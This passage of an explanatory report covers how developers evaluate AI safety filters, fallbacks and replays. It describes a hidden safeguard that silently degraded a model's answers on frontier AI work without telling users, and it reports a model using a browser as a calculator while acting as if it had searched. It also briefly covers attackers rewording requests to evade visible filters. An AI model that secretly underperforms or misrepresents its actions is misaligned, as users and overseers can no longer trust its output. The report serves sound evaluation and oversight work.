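Raghavan does not say whether the app rewrote users' prompts or Google changed the system in some other way. He describes the tuning as part of the feature, which was built on the image model Imagen 2. Any prompt-rewriting layer could have the same fault, because an instruction that improves a vague request can contradict a specific one.

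According to Raghavan, Google failed to allow for cases that clearly should not show a range. A test using only open prompts, such as "a person walking a dog", would have made the feature look successful. A better test would pair each open prompt with a specific one, such as "a doctor" with "a doctor in sixteenth-century Japan", then score the open prompts for variety and the specific ones for matching the description. Google would also have needed to repeat the test after launch to catch the growing number of refusals.

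Users could spot many of these mistakes at once because the picture didn't match what they had asked for. A programmer who receives slightly worse code than the model could have written has no similar mismatch to notice.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguards

Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on June 9, 2026, included the hidden safeguard mentioned in the first section. The safeguard weakened answers to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building training systems or designing AI chips, without notifying the user. It did this by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or fine-tuning a few weights.

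*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) points out that the hidden safeguard appeared only in the 319-page system card. The launch announcement covered only the other classifiers and included a promise to tell users whenever one of them sent a request to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic worried that other developers would use Fable 5 to build equally risky models faster, without equivalent precautions. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but it expected the companies it was most concerned about to ignore the ban.

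Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations might have noticed the safeguard much more than the overall average suggests. If they each sent an average amount of traffic, it would have affected roughly 30% of their requests. They probably sent more than average, which would make the share smaller but still far above 0.03%.

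Early prototypes of the safeguard caused Mythos 5 to fail repeatedly in its reasoning and to show what Anthropic describes as apparent distress. Anthropic had expected the safeguard to make the model less useful for this work but otherwise have little effect on its behaviour. It reports that the version it launched caused no more apparent distress than the model showed without the safeguard. The prototypes show that weakening one ability can disrupt a model in other ways, which a developer will find only by comparing the model's behaviour with and without the change.

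### Objections and reversal

Many of the objections were about secrecy. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, wrote that he develops a small travel app and trains some of its AI components himself. If Claude gave him bad advice on one of these, he could not tell whether the model had made a mistake, the problem had no solution, or a hidden rule had taken effect. He also argued that the boundary of "frontier" work was unclear, because ordinary companies now use techniques that only AI laboratories used a few years ago.

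Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less capable without telling its user is misaligned. He asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it did for biology. Forethought argued that the safeguard also conflicted with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants the model to behave. Claude is meant, under that document, to be open about any way it is not helping as well as it can.

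Other critics objected to the restriction itself, and telling users about it does not answer their objections. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who argued that Anthropic was increasing an imbalance of power by using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy lent support to the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies.

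Anthropic announced the day after launch that it would make the safeguard visible, and it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". By June 11, it had revised the system card. Flagged requests would now get the same visible fallback or refusal as requests about biology.

### Why hide a safeguard?

In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic said it originally chose a hidden safeguard because attackers can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust and takes time to build. A hidden safeguard could have a narrower target, which the company said allowed it to release the model quickly with very few false positives.

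Hiding a safeguard makes it harder for attackers to get around. If an attacker sees a notice each time the system flags a request, they can keep rewording the request until the notice disappears. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* cites a method developed by the UK AI Security Institute that automates this kind of search. To defend against it, a developer may have to block a wider range of requests, including many harmless ones. If the safeguard is hidden, the attacker sees no notice and has to work out whether each answer is slightly worse than it should be.

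Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after the change. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reported that the new safeguard sent a request to Opus 4.8 while they were checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The answer was good enough that they would have missed the switch if they had not been notified.

It is less clear how well hiding the safeguard would have worked against a determined opponent. Another commenter expected Chinese developers to learn to recognise the weakened answers within hours, but someone else replied that this would be difficult for anyone who had never seen the model's full ability. Another question in the essay is why Anthropic did not use hidden safeguards for cyberattacks and biology, where misuse seems more dangerous, if they are harder to defeat.

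The harm from false positives depends on how many there are and also on whether users know about them. A user who knows about a false positive gets a somewhat weaker model and can go elsewhere, but one who doesn't know may get a flawed design and spend weeks building it. This makes *B* in the earlier calculation larger when the override is hidden. If a hidden mistake does 20 times as much harm as a visible one, a visible safeguard could make ten times as many mistakes as a hidden one and still do half the harm.

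Hiding the safeguard also makes its false positives harder to reduce. Users can't report mistakes they don't know about, so the developer loses a source of examples for improving the classifier. Outsiders would have had to trust Anthropic's claim that there were very few false positives.

### What hidden changes do to outside tests

Visible fallbacks complicated the testing of Fable 5, but testers could count the diverted tasks and choose how to score them. They can't do this when a change is hidden. Suppose a model would solve 80% of a benchmark's 200 machine-learning tasks without safeguards, but a hidden safeguard affects 40 of the tasks and reduces the success rate on those to 50%. The tester sees an overall score of 74% and will probably conclude that the model is weaker than it is. If the safeguard were visible, the tester could report that it had affected 40 tasks and give the score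 for the other 160 separately.

A general benchmark would probably miss a safeguard that affects 0.03% of requests, because in 1,000 tasks resembling ordinary traffic it would affect only 0.3 on average. To find the effect, a tester would have to suspect a particular subject and write many tasks about it. They would need about 290 tasks with the safeguard and another 290 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 70%.

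Most outsiders could not have run the tasks without the safeguard, because they had no access to Mythos 5. Comparing Fable 5's results on machine-learning tasks with its results on other programming tasks would not have settled the question, since the machine-learning tasks might have been harder.

A hidden safeguard also gives users reason to doubt answers it didn't affect. Suppose 10% of Fable 5's ordinary answers are bad, compared with 50% of the weakened ones. If the safeguard affects 0.03% of requests, weakened answers make up only about one in 670 bad answers, and most users have no reason to suspect it. For an organisation where it affects 30% of requests, they make up about two in three. Users can't tell which group they are in, which helps explain why Anthropic's low estimate did little to reassure people whose work was close to the safeguard's boundary.

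The public learned about the safeguard because Anthropic had disclosed it in the system card. Forethought warns that another company might disclose nothing, and could apply a hidden change to one political group or even one person, then remove it quickly. Outsiders would find this very hard to detect. Forethought therefore proposes that companies publish a "system spec" describing how the whole deployed system should behave, and promise not to use undisclosed changes of this kind. Employees could then report a breach. Forethought considers such promises fairly weak protection and thinks independent verification should eventually follow.

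## How can a blocked or replaced output be judged?

When an input filter blocks a request, the model never writes an answer, so nobody can check whether that answer would have been harmful or see what the user would have done with it. To judge the block, a developer needs evidence about both the missing answer and its consequences.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions. A court can learn whether a defendant would miss the hearing or commit a crime only if the judge releases them. In this *selective labels problem*, the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Judges release the people they consider safe, so an algorithm that predicts well for released defendants may predict badly for those who were detained.

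The problem makes a more lenient system harder to evaluate than a stricter one. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives the example of a small-loans company that compared an AI system with its loan officers. The company could look up whether borrowers repaid loans that the officers had approved and the AI would have refused, but it had no repayment records for loans that the officers had refused and the AI would have approved. Similarly, a developer can use past traffic to find out what a stricter filter would have caught, but not what harm a looser one would have let through.

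The developer can still work out a range for the answer. If the old filter blocked 10,000 requests last month and a looser filter would have passed 3,000 of them, the looser one would have let through between 0 and 3,000 additional harmful requests. As D'Amour explains, the width of this range depends on how many cases the old system refused and the new one would accept. Narrowing it requires new evidence or further assumptions.

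### Replaying requests with the layer off

A developer can obtain the missing answer by resending the blocked request to the model with the layer switched off, in a closed setting where only evaluators can read the result. If the model refuses on its own, the block made little difference. If it answers, evaluators can grade the answer and fill in the four-cell table described earlier.

OpenAI has tested replay on a large scale, though to predict how new models would behave rather than to judge a filter. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation after a user's message and had a new model write the next answer. Another model graded these answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After each release, they graded real answers in the same way.

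When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. But replay's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming every rate would match the previous model's, partly because many rates barely changed.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the model was the same, any gap between the replayed and live rates had to come from differences between the replay software and the real product. These differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by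 a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. A developer can run a similar check on a filter by first replaying ordinary requests with every layer on and comparing the results with the live system's.

Replaying an agent is harder because agents need tools, and an unfiltered agent with real tools could cause the harm the developer wants to measure. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge model mistook the simulated ending of a coding session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after they gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access.

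### What a replay can get wrong

A model can respond differently to the same prompt, even at "temperature 0", a setting meant to remove randomness. *BELLS-O* (2026) used one model as a filter and ran it several times on identical prompts at this setting. The number of prompts that received no usable verdict varied between 260 and 299. Such variation matters little for an average over thousands of requests, but a developer who wants to judge a single block needs to replay the request several times. If the model would answer a harmful request 30% of the time, one replay has a 70% chance of showing a refusal, while ten replays have only about a 3% chance of all showing refusals.

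Conversations and long tasks are harder to judge because each step depends on the one before. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, stopped coding agents partway through a task and let either the same model or a different one continue. After an early switch to a different model, only 3–8% of the remaining steps in the original run still applied. When the same model continued, the figure was 27% for the smaller model and 74% for the larger one. The record of an uninterrupted run is therefore a poor guide to what happens after a mid-task fallback. To find out, the developer has to restart the task from the point of the fallback in a copy of its environment. The test provides strong evidence that runs diverge, but little evidence about success rates, because the models solved at most 3% of their tasks. Gonuguntla considers recorded answers sound for single questions, where the choice of model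 doesn't affect the question.

Users also react to being blocked. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a student who reworded a refused question as a request for advice, received an outline, then asked for a sample answer and got one. Another student insulted the chatbot and left. A count of refusals would treat both cases alike. If a filter blocks 100 people's harmful requests and 40 of them get the answer by rewording, it has prevented 60 harms rather than 100.

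A replay with the layer off can't show how users reword blocked requests, because the user has no block to react to. Developers can simulate this rewording with a language model that plays the user. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), one of the simulated user's instructions is to rephrase the request without arguing. Real users may be more or less persistent than simulated ones.

A randomised trial, which switches the filter on for some users and off for others, measures how people actually react. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports such a trial with about 100,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. The filter was supposed to hide all offensive comments but reduced views of them by 12%, and people read and wrote about as much as before. Such a trial is acceptable only if the content is mild enough to leave unfiltered for the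 comparison group.

Privacy rules limit which conversations a developer can replay. Williams and colleagues used only chats from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts and API traffic. Someone planning harm might prefer one of these channels, so misuse may be more common there. Outside researchers usually have no access to private chats. When the team replayed WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

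### Shadow tests before launch

A developer can preserve the base output by first testing a new layer in shadow mode, in which the model still answers the requests that the layer would have blocked. Users receive those answers, so a shadow test is safe only if the existing safeguards stay on or the possible harm is small.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a new Anthropic filter on real traffic in this way. It flagged 0.05% of requests, while an earlier version had refused 0.38%. Even if every flag was a mistake, the filter would wrongly block at most 500 requests in a million. But a low flag rate could also mean that the filter misses many attacks, so they separately tested how well it stops them, with more than 1,700 hours of attempts by people to get past it.

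Shadow tests are good at exposing mistakes that would recur every day. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a program that checks an AI agent's output for signs of fabrication, such as repeated boilerplate. On its first run, it flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources repeated for good reason. The developers corrected the rule the same day, and the checker then flagged nothing for 26 days. By the reasoning behind the 3/*n* bound, false alarms could still occur on up to about 11% of days. If the agent fabricated nothing in that time, those 26 days provide no evidence that the checker would catch a fabrication.

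A shadow test doesn't show how people react to being blocked, so a developer may need to follow it with a small trial. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway, software that passes employees' requests to models from several vendors. The company first runs new limits in shadow mode, where employees can see their usage but the gateway blocks nothing. It can then turn on enforcement for one pilot at a time.

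### Reviewing blocked and passed cases

Once a layer is in use, experts can review a random sample of its decisions. Meta's *Precision* explains how the company samples posts it has removed from Facebook and Instagram to estimate the share that actually broke its rules. Two reviewers may label the same post, and if they disagree, a third decides. Meta's *False Positive Volume* describes how the company also estimates the number of posts removed by mistake.

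Neither figure measures false negatives. Suppose two filters each block 1,000 requests, 900 of them harmful. The first misses 100 harmful requests and the second misses 10,000. Reviewers who read only the blocked requests would find that 90% of each filter's blocks were correct. But the first filter catches 90% of all harmful requests, and the second about 8%.

Facebook (2021) acknowledged a similar gap in another of its figures. Its systems had detected more than 97% of the removed hate speech before any user reported it, but that percentage leaves out hate speech that stayed up. The company therefore preferred *prevalence*, the share of content users see that breaks the rules. To measure it, reviewers have to sample content that passed the filter.

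Such samples must be large if failures are rare. If a share *p* of passed cases is harmful, a random sample of about 3/*p* has a 95% chance of containing at least one harmful case. The table assumes that a reviewer spends one minute on each case:

| Harmful share of passed cases | Sample needed | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 500 hours |
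| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 50,000 hours |

A sample of this size is only enough to find one failure. To estimate the rate to within about 50% either way, reviewers would need to find around 16 harmful cases, which takes a sample more than five times as large.

Reviewers can save time by looking more often where failures are likely. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this every day. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its score from a risk model. Even items with low scores can be selected, and Pinterest corrects for the uneven selection when it estimates how common violations are.

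For example, suppose a filter passes a million requests. It gave fairly high risk scores to 10,000 of them, of which 80 are harmful, and low scores to the other 990,000, of which 20 are harmful. A random sample of 2,000 would probably contain no harmful requests. If reviewers instead take 1,000 from each group, they should find about eight in the high-score group. Each of those represents ten requests, which gives the correct estimate of 80. They would probably find none in the low-score group, but that result would also be consistent with the group containing almost 3,000 harmful requests. Weighted sampling therefore helps reviewers find harmful requests that the filter nearly blocked, but rarely finds those to which it gave low scores.

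As with filters, reviewers' mistakes matter more when violations are rare. If 1,000 items in a million break the rules, and a reviewer catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, the reviewer will report about 900 real violations and 999 false ones. The measured rate would be nearly twice the true one. Dobi and colleagues give a correction:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (share of violations caught − false-positive rate)

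Here it gives (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.1%, which is correct. But the developer has to know the reviewer's false-positive rate very precisely. A simpler safeguard is to have a second expert check every violation the reviewer reports.

### Releasing a few blocked cases at random

Some payment companies deliberately let through a few payments that their filters would have blocked, to find out whether they are fraudulent. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explains how Stripe does this, using invented numbers. Out of a million payments, 100,000 score above the blocking threshold. Stripe releases a random 5% of these, and 4,000 of the 5,000 released payments turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 that scored above the threshold, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 were fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored below the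 threshold and went through. The threshold therefore catches an estimated 80,000 of 90,000 fraudulent payments, or 89%.

This is an *inverse-probability estimate*. It weights each observed case by one over its chance of being observed:

estimated total = sum of (outcome / chance of being observed)

A case with a 5% chance of release gets a weight of 20 if it is released, so on average it counts once. The chance of release can differ between cases. Manapat recommends releasing more payments near the threshold, where the filter is least certain, and very few with high scores.

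The same method could work for a chatbot filter. Suppose it flags 10,000 requests in a week, and the outcome is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one:

| Risk score | Flagged | Chance of release | Released | Harmful among released | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6,000 | 10% | 600 | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| Medium | 3,000 | 2% | 60 | 6 | 50 | 300 |
| High | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | Unknown | None | Unknown |

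An estimated 360 of the 9,000 low- and medium-score requests are harmful, or 4%. Without weights, the developer would calculate 12 out of 660, or 1.8%, because low-score requests make up most of the sample. The 95% range for the estimate is very roughly 120 to 600, mainly because each harmful medium-score request in the sample counts 50 times. Releasing more requests would narrow the range but let through more harmful requests than the 12 in this sample.

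The developer can use these results to reconsider the threshold. Only 1% of low-score requests are harmful, so by the rule given earlier, blocking them is justified only if a missed harm is more than 99 times as bad as a wrongful block. Such calculations require a record of each request's score, its chance of release, the filter's original decision and what the system did.

Randomly releasing some blocked cases is more useful for payments than for chatbots. Cardholders dispute fraudulent payments, usually within two months, but nobody reports what a chatbot user did with an answer. Evaluators would have to grade the answer itself, which they could get from a closed replay without any risk. A real release adds evidence about how the user responds, such as whether they ask follow-up questions. This may justify letting through a few off-topic requests or mild insults, but it is a weak reason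 to release anything dangerous.

According to Adyen's *Control traffic*, the payment company settles a very small random share of payments regardless of their risk, but it too sets limits, excluding payments of €2,000 or more and those from high-risk countries. The results therefore can't show how accurately its customers' rules block large payments.

### Learning from the logs of routers and fallbacks

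A *router* sends each question to one of several models, often to save money. Its logs contain only the chosen model's answer. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, warn that if harder questions go to a larger model, that model may look worse than it is. Inverse-probability weights can correct this. In the following example, a router sends 90% of hard questions and 10% of easy ones to the large model:

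| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hard questions | 630 of 900 right | 50 of 100 right |
| 1,000 easy questions | 95 of 100 right | 810 of 900 right |
| Accuracy in the logs | 72.5% | 86.0% |
| Accuracy after weighting | 82.5% | 70.0% |

The large model is better on both kinds of question but looks 13.5 points worse in the logs. With weighting, each of its 95 right answers to easy questions counts ten times, because the model had only a 10% chance of receiving an easy one.

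Weighting the logs works only if every kind of question had some chance of going to each model and the logs contain everything that influenced the choice. If a fallback diverts every flagged request, the main model has no chance of answering one, so weighting can't show how well it would have done on those requests.

Weighting also works poorly when applied to the text itself. A developer could judge a new model from an old model's answers by giving more weight to those the new model is more likely to write. If the new model is 5% more likely than the old model to write each of 500 words in an answer, that answer gets a weight of about 39 billion and overwhelms the others. *OTROPE* (2026) proposes a method that avoids calculating these probabilities. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) instead trains a simulator on the logs and runs the new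 model inside it.

A more modest approach weights only a few simple choices. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) did this for a health coach's choice of tool and style at each turn. It had only 23 sessions and did not claim to measure the effect on whole conversations. A filter's decision to block or pass is just as simple, so the method suits filters better than comparisons of long texts.

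### When the chance of release is zero

Inverse-probability weighting fails for requests that the developer never releases, because there are no observed outcomes to weight and the weight would be one divided by zero. In the chatbot example, anywhere from none to all of the 1,000 high-score requests could be harmful, so the total number of harmful flagged requests is between about 360 and 1,360, even before allowing for sampling error.

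Giving high-score requests a tiny chance of release would hardly help. At 1 in 10,000, the developer would expect to release one every ten weeks, and if it was harmful, it would count as 10,000 harmful requests.

For the most dangerous subjects, the chance of randomly letting a question past the filter should be zero. Even after Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, the filter still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design. Letting a random few of these through to measure the filter's accuracy would risk the misuse it is there to prevent.

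Closed replay can still show whether the model would have given a dangerous answer, and attack tests can show how hard it is to get past the filter. Neither can show whether the person who sent the request would have acted on the answer.

Experts can also judge the blocked requests themselves. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes substituting experts' judgements for missing outcomes when the experts consistently agree, provided that their agreement reflects real knowledge. If they all share an exaggerated fear of a subject, the evaluation will repeat it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) evaluates predictions for patients whose treatment prevented anyone from observing whether they would recover. It compares these predictions with experts' guesses and evaluates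 them separately from predictions for patients with known outcomes. A developer could likewise report results separately for released and never-released requests, so that readers can tell which results depend on expert opinion.

Giving vetted users more access can reveal legitimate real-world requests that the ordinary filter would block. Anthropic, for example, has a verification programme that gives life-science professionals access to some of its models with looser biology safeguards. But the programme selects people for being trustworthy, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how anonymous users would behave with the same access.

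## How can an error be traced to the model or to a layer?

The component that wrote a wrong answer may not have caused the error. If a filter mistakenly sends a question to a weaker model that gets it wrong, the filter caused the error even though the weaker model wrote the answer. To prevent similar errors, a developer has to establish both which component wrote the answer and which one caused the error.

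Tracing an error to the model or to a layer usually takes a record made when the error occurred. A later replay may give a different result, because the provider may have retrained the filter and the model may not answer the same way twice.

### What to record for each case

| Item | What to store |
|---|---|
| Request | The text the user sent, and the text the model received if a layer changed it |
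| Base output | The model's answer, or the reason there is none |
| Each layer | Its version, verdict, score, threshold and reason, and how much of the text it checked |
| Model | The model the application asked for and the one that answered |
| Final output | The text the user received |
| Later outcome | A complaint, a correction, a repaid loan or a reviewer's grade, with its date |

The record also has to distinguish a layer that approved a text from one that never examined it. In Bedrock, for example, a guardrail attached to a conversation does not check the results that tools return or the instructions the model writes for them, according to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*. A developer can also mark one part of a message for checking. According to one passage on the page, the guardrail then skips the rest entirely, but according to another, a word filter may still check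 it. Bedrock's log gives the number of characters checked (39 out of 72 in AWS's example). A developer who stores only "no problem found" would lose that information.

### Following one wrong answer

Suppose a garden centre's assistant tells a customer how much weedkiller concentrate to put in a 5-litre sprayer. The label prescribes 20 ml per litre, so the right answer is 100 ml. The record reads:

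| Step | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 14 | Flagged as "dangerous chemicals", with a score of 0.81 against a threshold of 0.80 |
| Main model | 6 | Did not run, so there is no base output |
| Fallback model | 4 | "Add 20 ml of concentrate to the sprayer." |
| Output filter | 9 | Passed, with a score of 0.12 |
| Outcome, three weeks later | | The customer complains that the weeds survived |

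The error came from the fallback model, which gave the amount for one litre. The output filter worked as intended, since it checks for dangerous content and not arithmetic. The input filter flagged a harmless question, though the question barely met its criteria for flagging.

The developer can replay the question on the main model to find out whether that flag caused the error. If nine of ten replays give 100 ml, the customer would probably have got the right answer without the filter. If only one does, the diversion made little difference, and both models need improvement.

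The developer can then run the question through version 13 of the filter. If the old version gives it a score of 0.62, the update probably caused the error. One complaint is still a poor reason to raise the threshold. The developer should first look at all the requests that version 14 flags and version 13 passes.

A developer who saw only the final answer and the product's name would probably have blamed the main model. Improving that model would not have helped this customer, because the question never reached it.

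### What Anthropic discloses about a fallback

When Fable 5 falls back to another model, the way to find out depends on the interface. Anthropic notifies the user in its apps. In the API, the response object contains either a refusal with a category or, if server-side fallback is turned on, a record of the switch. Some other interfaces emit a separate session event. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testers of Agents' Last Exam had to search the logs for such events to learn which model had answered.

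The API gives the most detail. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a stop reason, "refusal", for requests that a classifier has blocked, so a developer can tell these from answers in which the model itself declines. A refusal can have one of five categories: cybersecurity, biology, frontier model development, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, or general harms. Some refusals fit none of these and have no category. The documentation lists no field for the classifier's version or score, so the developer can't tell a borderline decision from a clear one.

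Even with these fields, a developer can easily credit an answer to the wrong model. After a fallback, Anthropic sends later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, provided they also have fallback turned on. No model has declined these later requests, so the responses lack the usual marker of a switch. In a conversation of 20 answers with a flag on the third, the marker may appear once, although the fallback model wrote 18 of the answers. A developer who counts markers would put the fallback model's share at 5% instead of 90%. To get the right figure, the developer has to read the list of attempts that comes with each response.

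A flag has a similar after-effect in the apps, where the user stays on the Opus model for the rest of the conversation unless they switch back. A mistake in the tenth answer may therefore result from a flag on the second question. Tracing the mistake also depends on the flag's category, because Fable models now send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5.

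A classifier can also interrupt an answer partway through. If the application is streaming the answer to the user, the fallback model continues from the text already written. The stream opens with the name of the first model, so a program that records only that name will attribute the whole answer to the first model. If the fallback model's part is wrong, the developer also has to check whether it built on a mistake in the first model's part.

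Without streaming, Anthropic leaves the first model's unfinished text out of the response, and the fallback model starts from scratch. The developer can see how many tokens the first model produced but can't examine this partial base output.

Some refusals have more to do with capacity than with safety. If the fallback model is overloaded, the developer gets the original refusal instead of an answer. The same question, with the same classifier result, might therefore get an answer at one time of day and a refusal at another.

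Ordinary monitoring may miss or misclassify blocked outputs. Anthropic returns a refusal with HTTP status 200, the web's code for success, so a dashboard will not count it as an error and may count it as a success. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, which covers a gateway that passes requests to AI models, describes a default of 400 for a block. That is the code for a malformed request, so a dashboard may count the block as the customer's mistake. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and fallback answers separately and to set an alert on the gap between them.

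### Bedrock, Azure and a common standard

Bedrock can preserve the model's original output when a guardrail masks personal information. Suppose a user asks who wrote *Emma* and gets the answer "{NAME}". If the developer has enabled tracing, the log contains the original answer ("Jane Austen"), the text the filter matched, and the action it took. Without tracing, the developer couldn't tell whether the guardrail had masked or blocked something, because AWS uses the same stop reason for both.

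On Azure, which hosts OpenAI's models among others, Microsoft attaches content-filter annotations to each response. For hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, they show the severity and whether the filter blocked the text. Microsoft annotates the question and the answer separately, so a developer can see which one the filter flagged. For personal information, the annotations also show whether the filter removed anything.

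Microsoft can return annotations for filters that the developer has set not to block. The developer can therefore run these filters as a permanent shadow test and later compare their severity ratings with complaints.

A record of an Azure case also needs the name of the guardrail, because two requests to the same model on the same day may go through different filters. A developer can replace the model's assigned guardrail with another for a single request, but Azure ignores that choice and applies the default if the request includes images. If the model runs inside an agent, the agent's guardrail replaces the model's. Microsoft's example response does not include the guardrail's name.

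OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording how software operates, and it is developing common field names for AI products. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has separate fields for the model the application requested and the model that responded, and comparing them can reveal many fallbacks. It also has fields for the conversation and the reason the model stopped. But its fields for a model call don't include a filter's verdict, score or version.

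Microsoft has added fields to its own package, described in *Interface GuardrailFinding*, for the policy's name and version, the category of risk, its severity and a score. Only the category and severity are required, so errors might be traceable to a particular version of a policy in one product that uses the package but not in another.

| | Claude API | Bedrock | Azure | OpenTelemetry (model call) |
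|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for a block | One of five categories, or none | The topic or type of personal data | Category and severity | Stop reason only |
| Version of the layer | No field | The developer specifies it in the request | The developer has to log the guardrail's name | No field |
| Text before the layer acted | Only what was streamed before a block | The answer before masking, with tracing on | Not in the annotations | Optional |

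The common standard isn't finished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reported that the standard moved to its own repository in June 2026 and still had no official release on August 21. A company that builds on it now should record which version it used, because field names may change.

None of these fields would reveal a safeguard that the provider has chosen to hide, like the one Fable 5 had at launch.

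### The stairstep report

Records of individual cases can explain individual errors, but to find out which stage of a process tends to help, companies that forecast sales use a *stairstep report*. This table of forecast value added, like the one shown earlier, compares each stage with the previous stage and with the naive forecast.

Doherty illustrates the process with an apple seller who has sold eight apples a month for three months. The software predicts ten. The marketing department expects more because of a new slogan, and the sales department more again because of a price cut. Operations then lowers the figure because a sorting machine will be out of action, and finally everyone meets to agree on a forecast. Doherty gives no figures after the first two, so the rest of this table is invented. It assumes that customers buy 11 apples:

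| Stage | Forecast | Error | Gain over the stage before | Gain over the naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 8 | 3 | | |
| Software | 10 | 1 | +2 | +2 |
| Marketing | 13 | 2 | −1 | +1 |
| Sales | 15 | 4 | −2 | −1 |
| Operations | 12 | 1 | +3 | +2 |
| Final meeting | 13 | 2 | −1 | +1 |

Each stage's gain is measured against the stage before it, so the gains always add up to the gain of the whole process, which is +1 here. One month is too short to prove anything about any department, and Gilliland, whom Doherty quotes, warns against drawing conclusions from a single period.

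A developer can build the same report for an AI product, with a row for the base model and one for each layer. This requires storing the text after every stage, not just the first and last versions. The naive row could be an older or cheaper model or, for a safety filter, a list of banned words. If an expensive filter performs only slightly better than the list, the developer may not need it.

The scores in the apple table can also mislead, because each stage's score depends on the changes made before it. Operations has the best score, +3, because it undid the mistakes of marketing and sales. If it had subtracted its three apples directly from the software's forecast of ten, the forecast would have been seven, the error would have been four, and operations would have scored −3.

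### Dividing credit between layers

Layers in an AI system have the same problem. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 test questions four times, with different layers switched on:

| Layers on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A only | 84% |
| B only | 83% |
| A and B | 85% |

If a stairstep report adds layer A first, A gets 4 points and B gets 1. If it adds B first, B gets 3 points and A gets 2. Both reports are arithmetically correct and add up to the 5 points that the layers contribute together. If a different team owns each layer, each could produce an honest report that adds its own layer first.

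The *Shapley value*, which takes its name from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, settles this by averaging over all possible orders:

credit for A = ½ × (84 − 80) + ½ × (85 − 83) = 3 points

credit for B = ½ × (83 − 80) + ½ × (85 − 84) = 2 points

A simple case shows why this is reasonable. Suppose neither layer ever breaks a right answer. A alone fixes 40 answers, B alone fixes 30, and together they fix 50. Either layer can therefore fix 20 of the 50, only A can fix another 20, and only B can fix the remaining 10. The Shapley value splits the shared 20 equally, which gives A 30 fixes (3 points) and B 20 (2 points).

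"Order" here means the order in which the developer adds layers to the calculation. The order in which the layers run in the product should stay fixed, because changing it would create a different system. If B normally rewrites A's text, running B first would give it different text, and the combined accuracy might no longer be 85%.

The number of combinations to test doubles with each added layer, from eight with three layers to 1,024 with ten. A developer with many layers can estimate the credits from a random sample of orders, or treat layers that always work together as a single layer.

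A small credit can also be due to chance, even after averaging over orders. B's last point is a net gain of ten answers in 1,000. If B fixed ten answers and broke none, that is good evidence of a benefit. But if it fixed 60 and broke 50, the McNemar statistic is only 0.9, and the gain could easily be luck.

### When switching one layer off is enough

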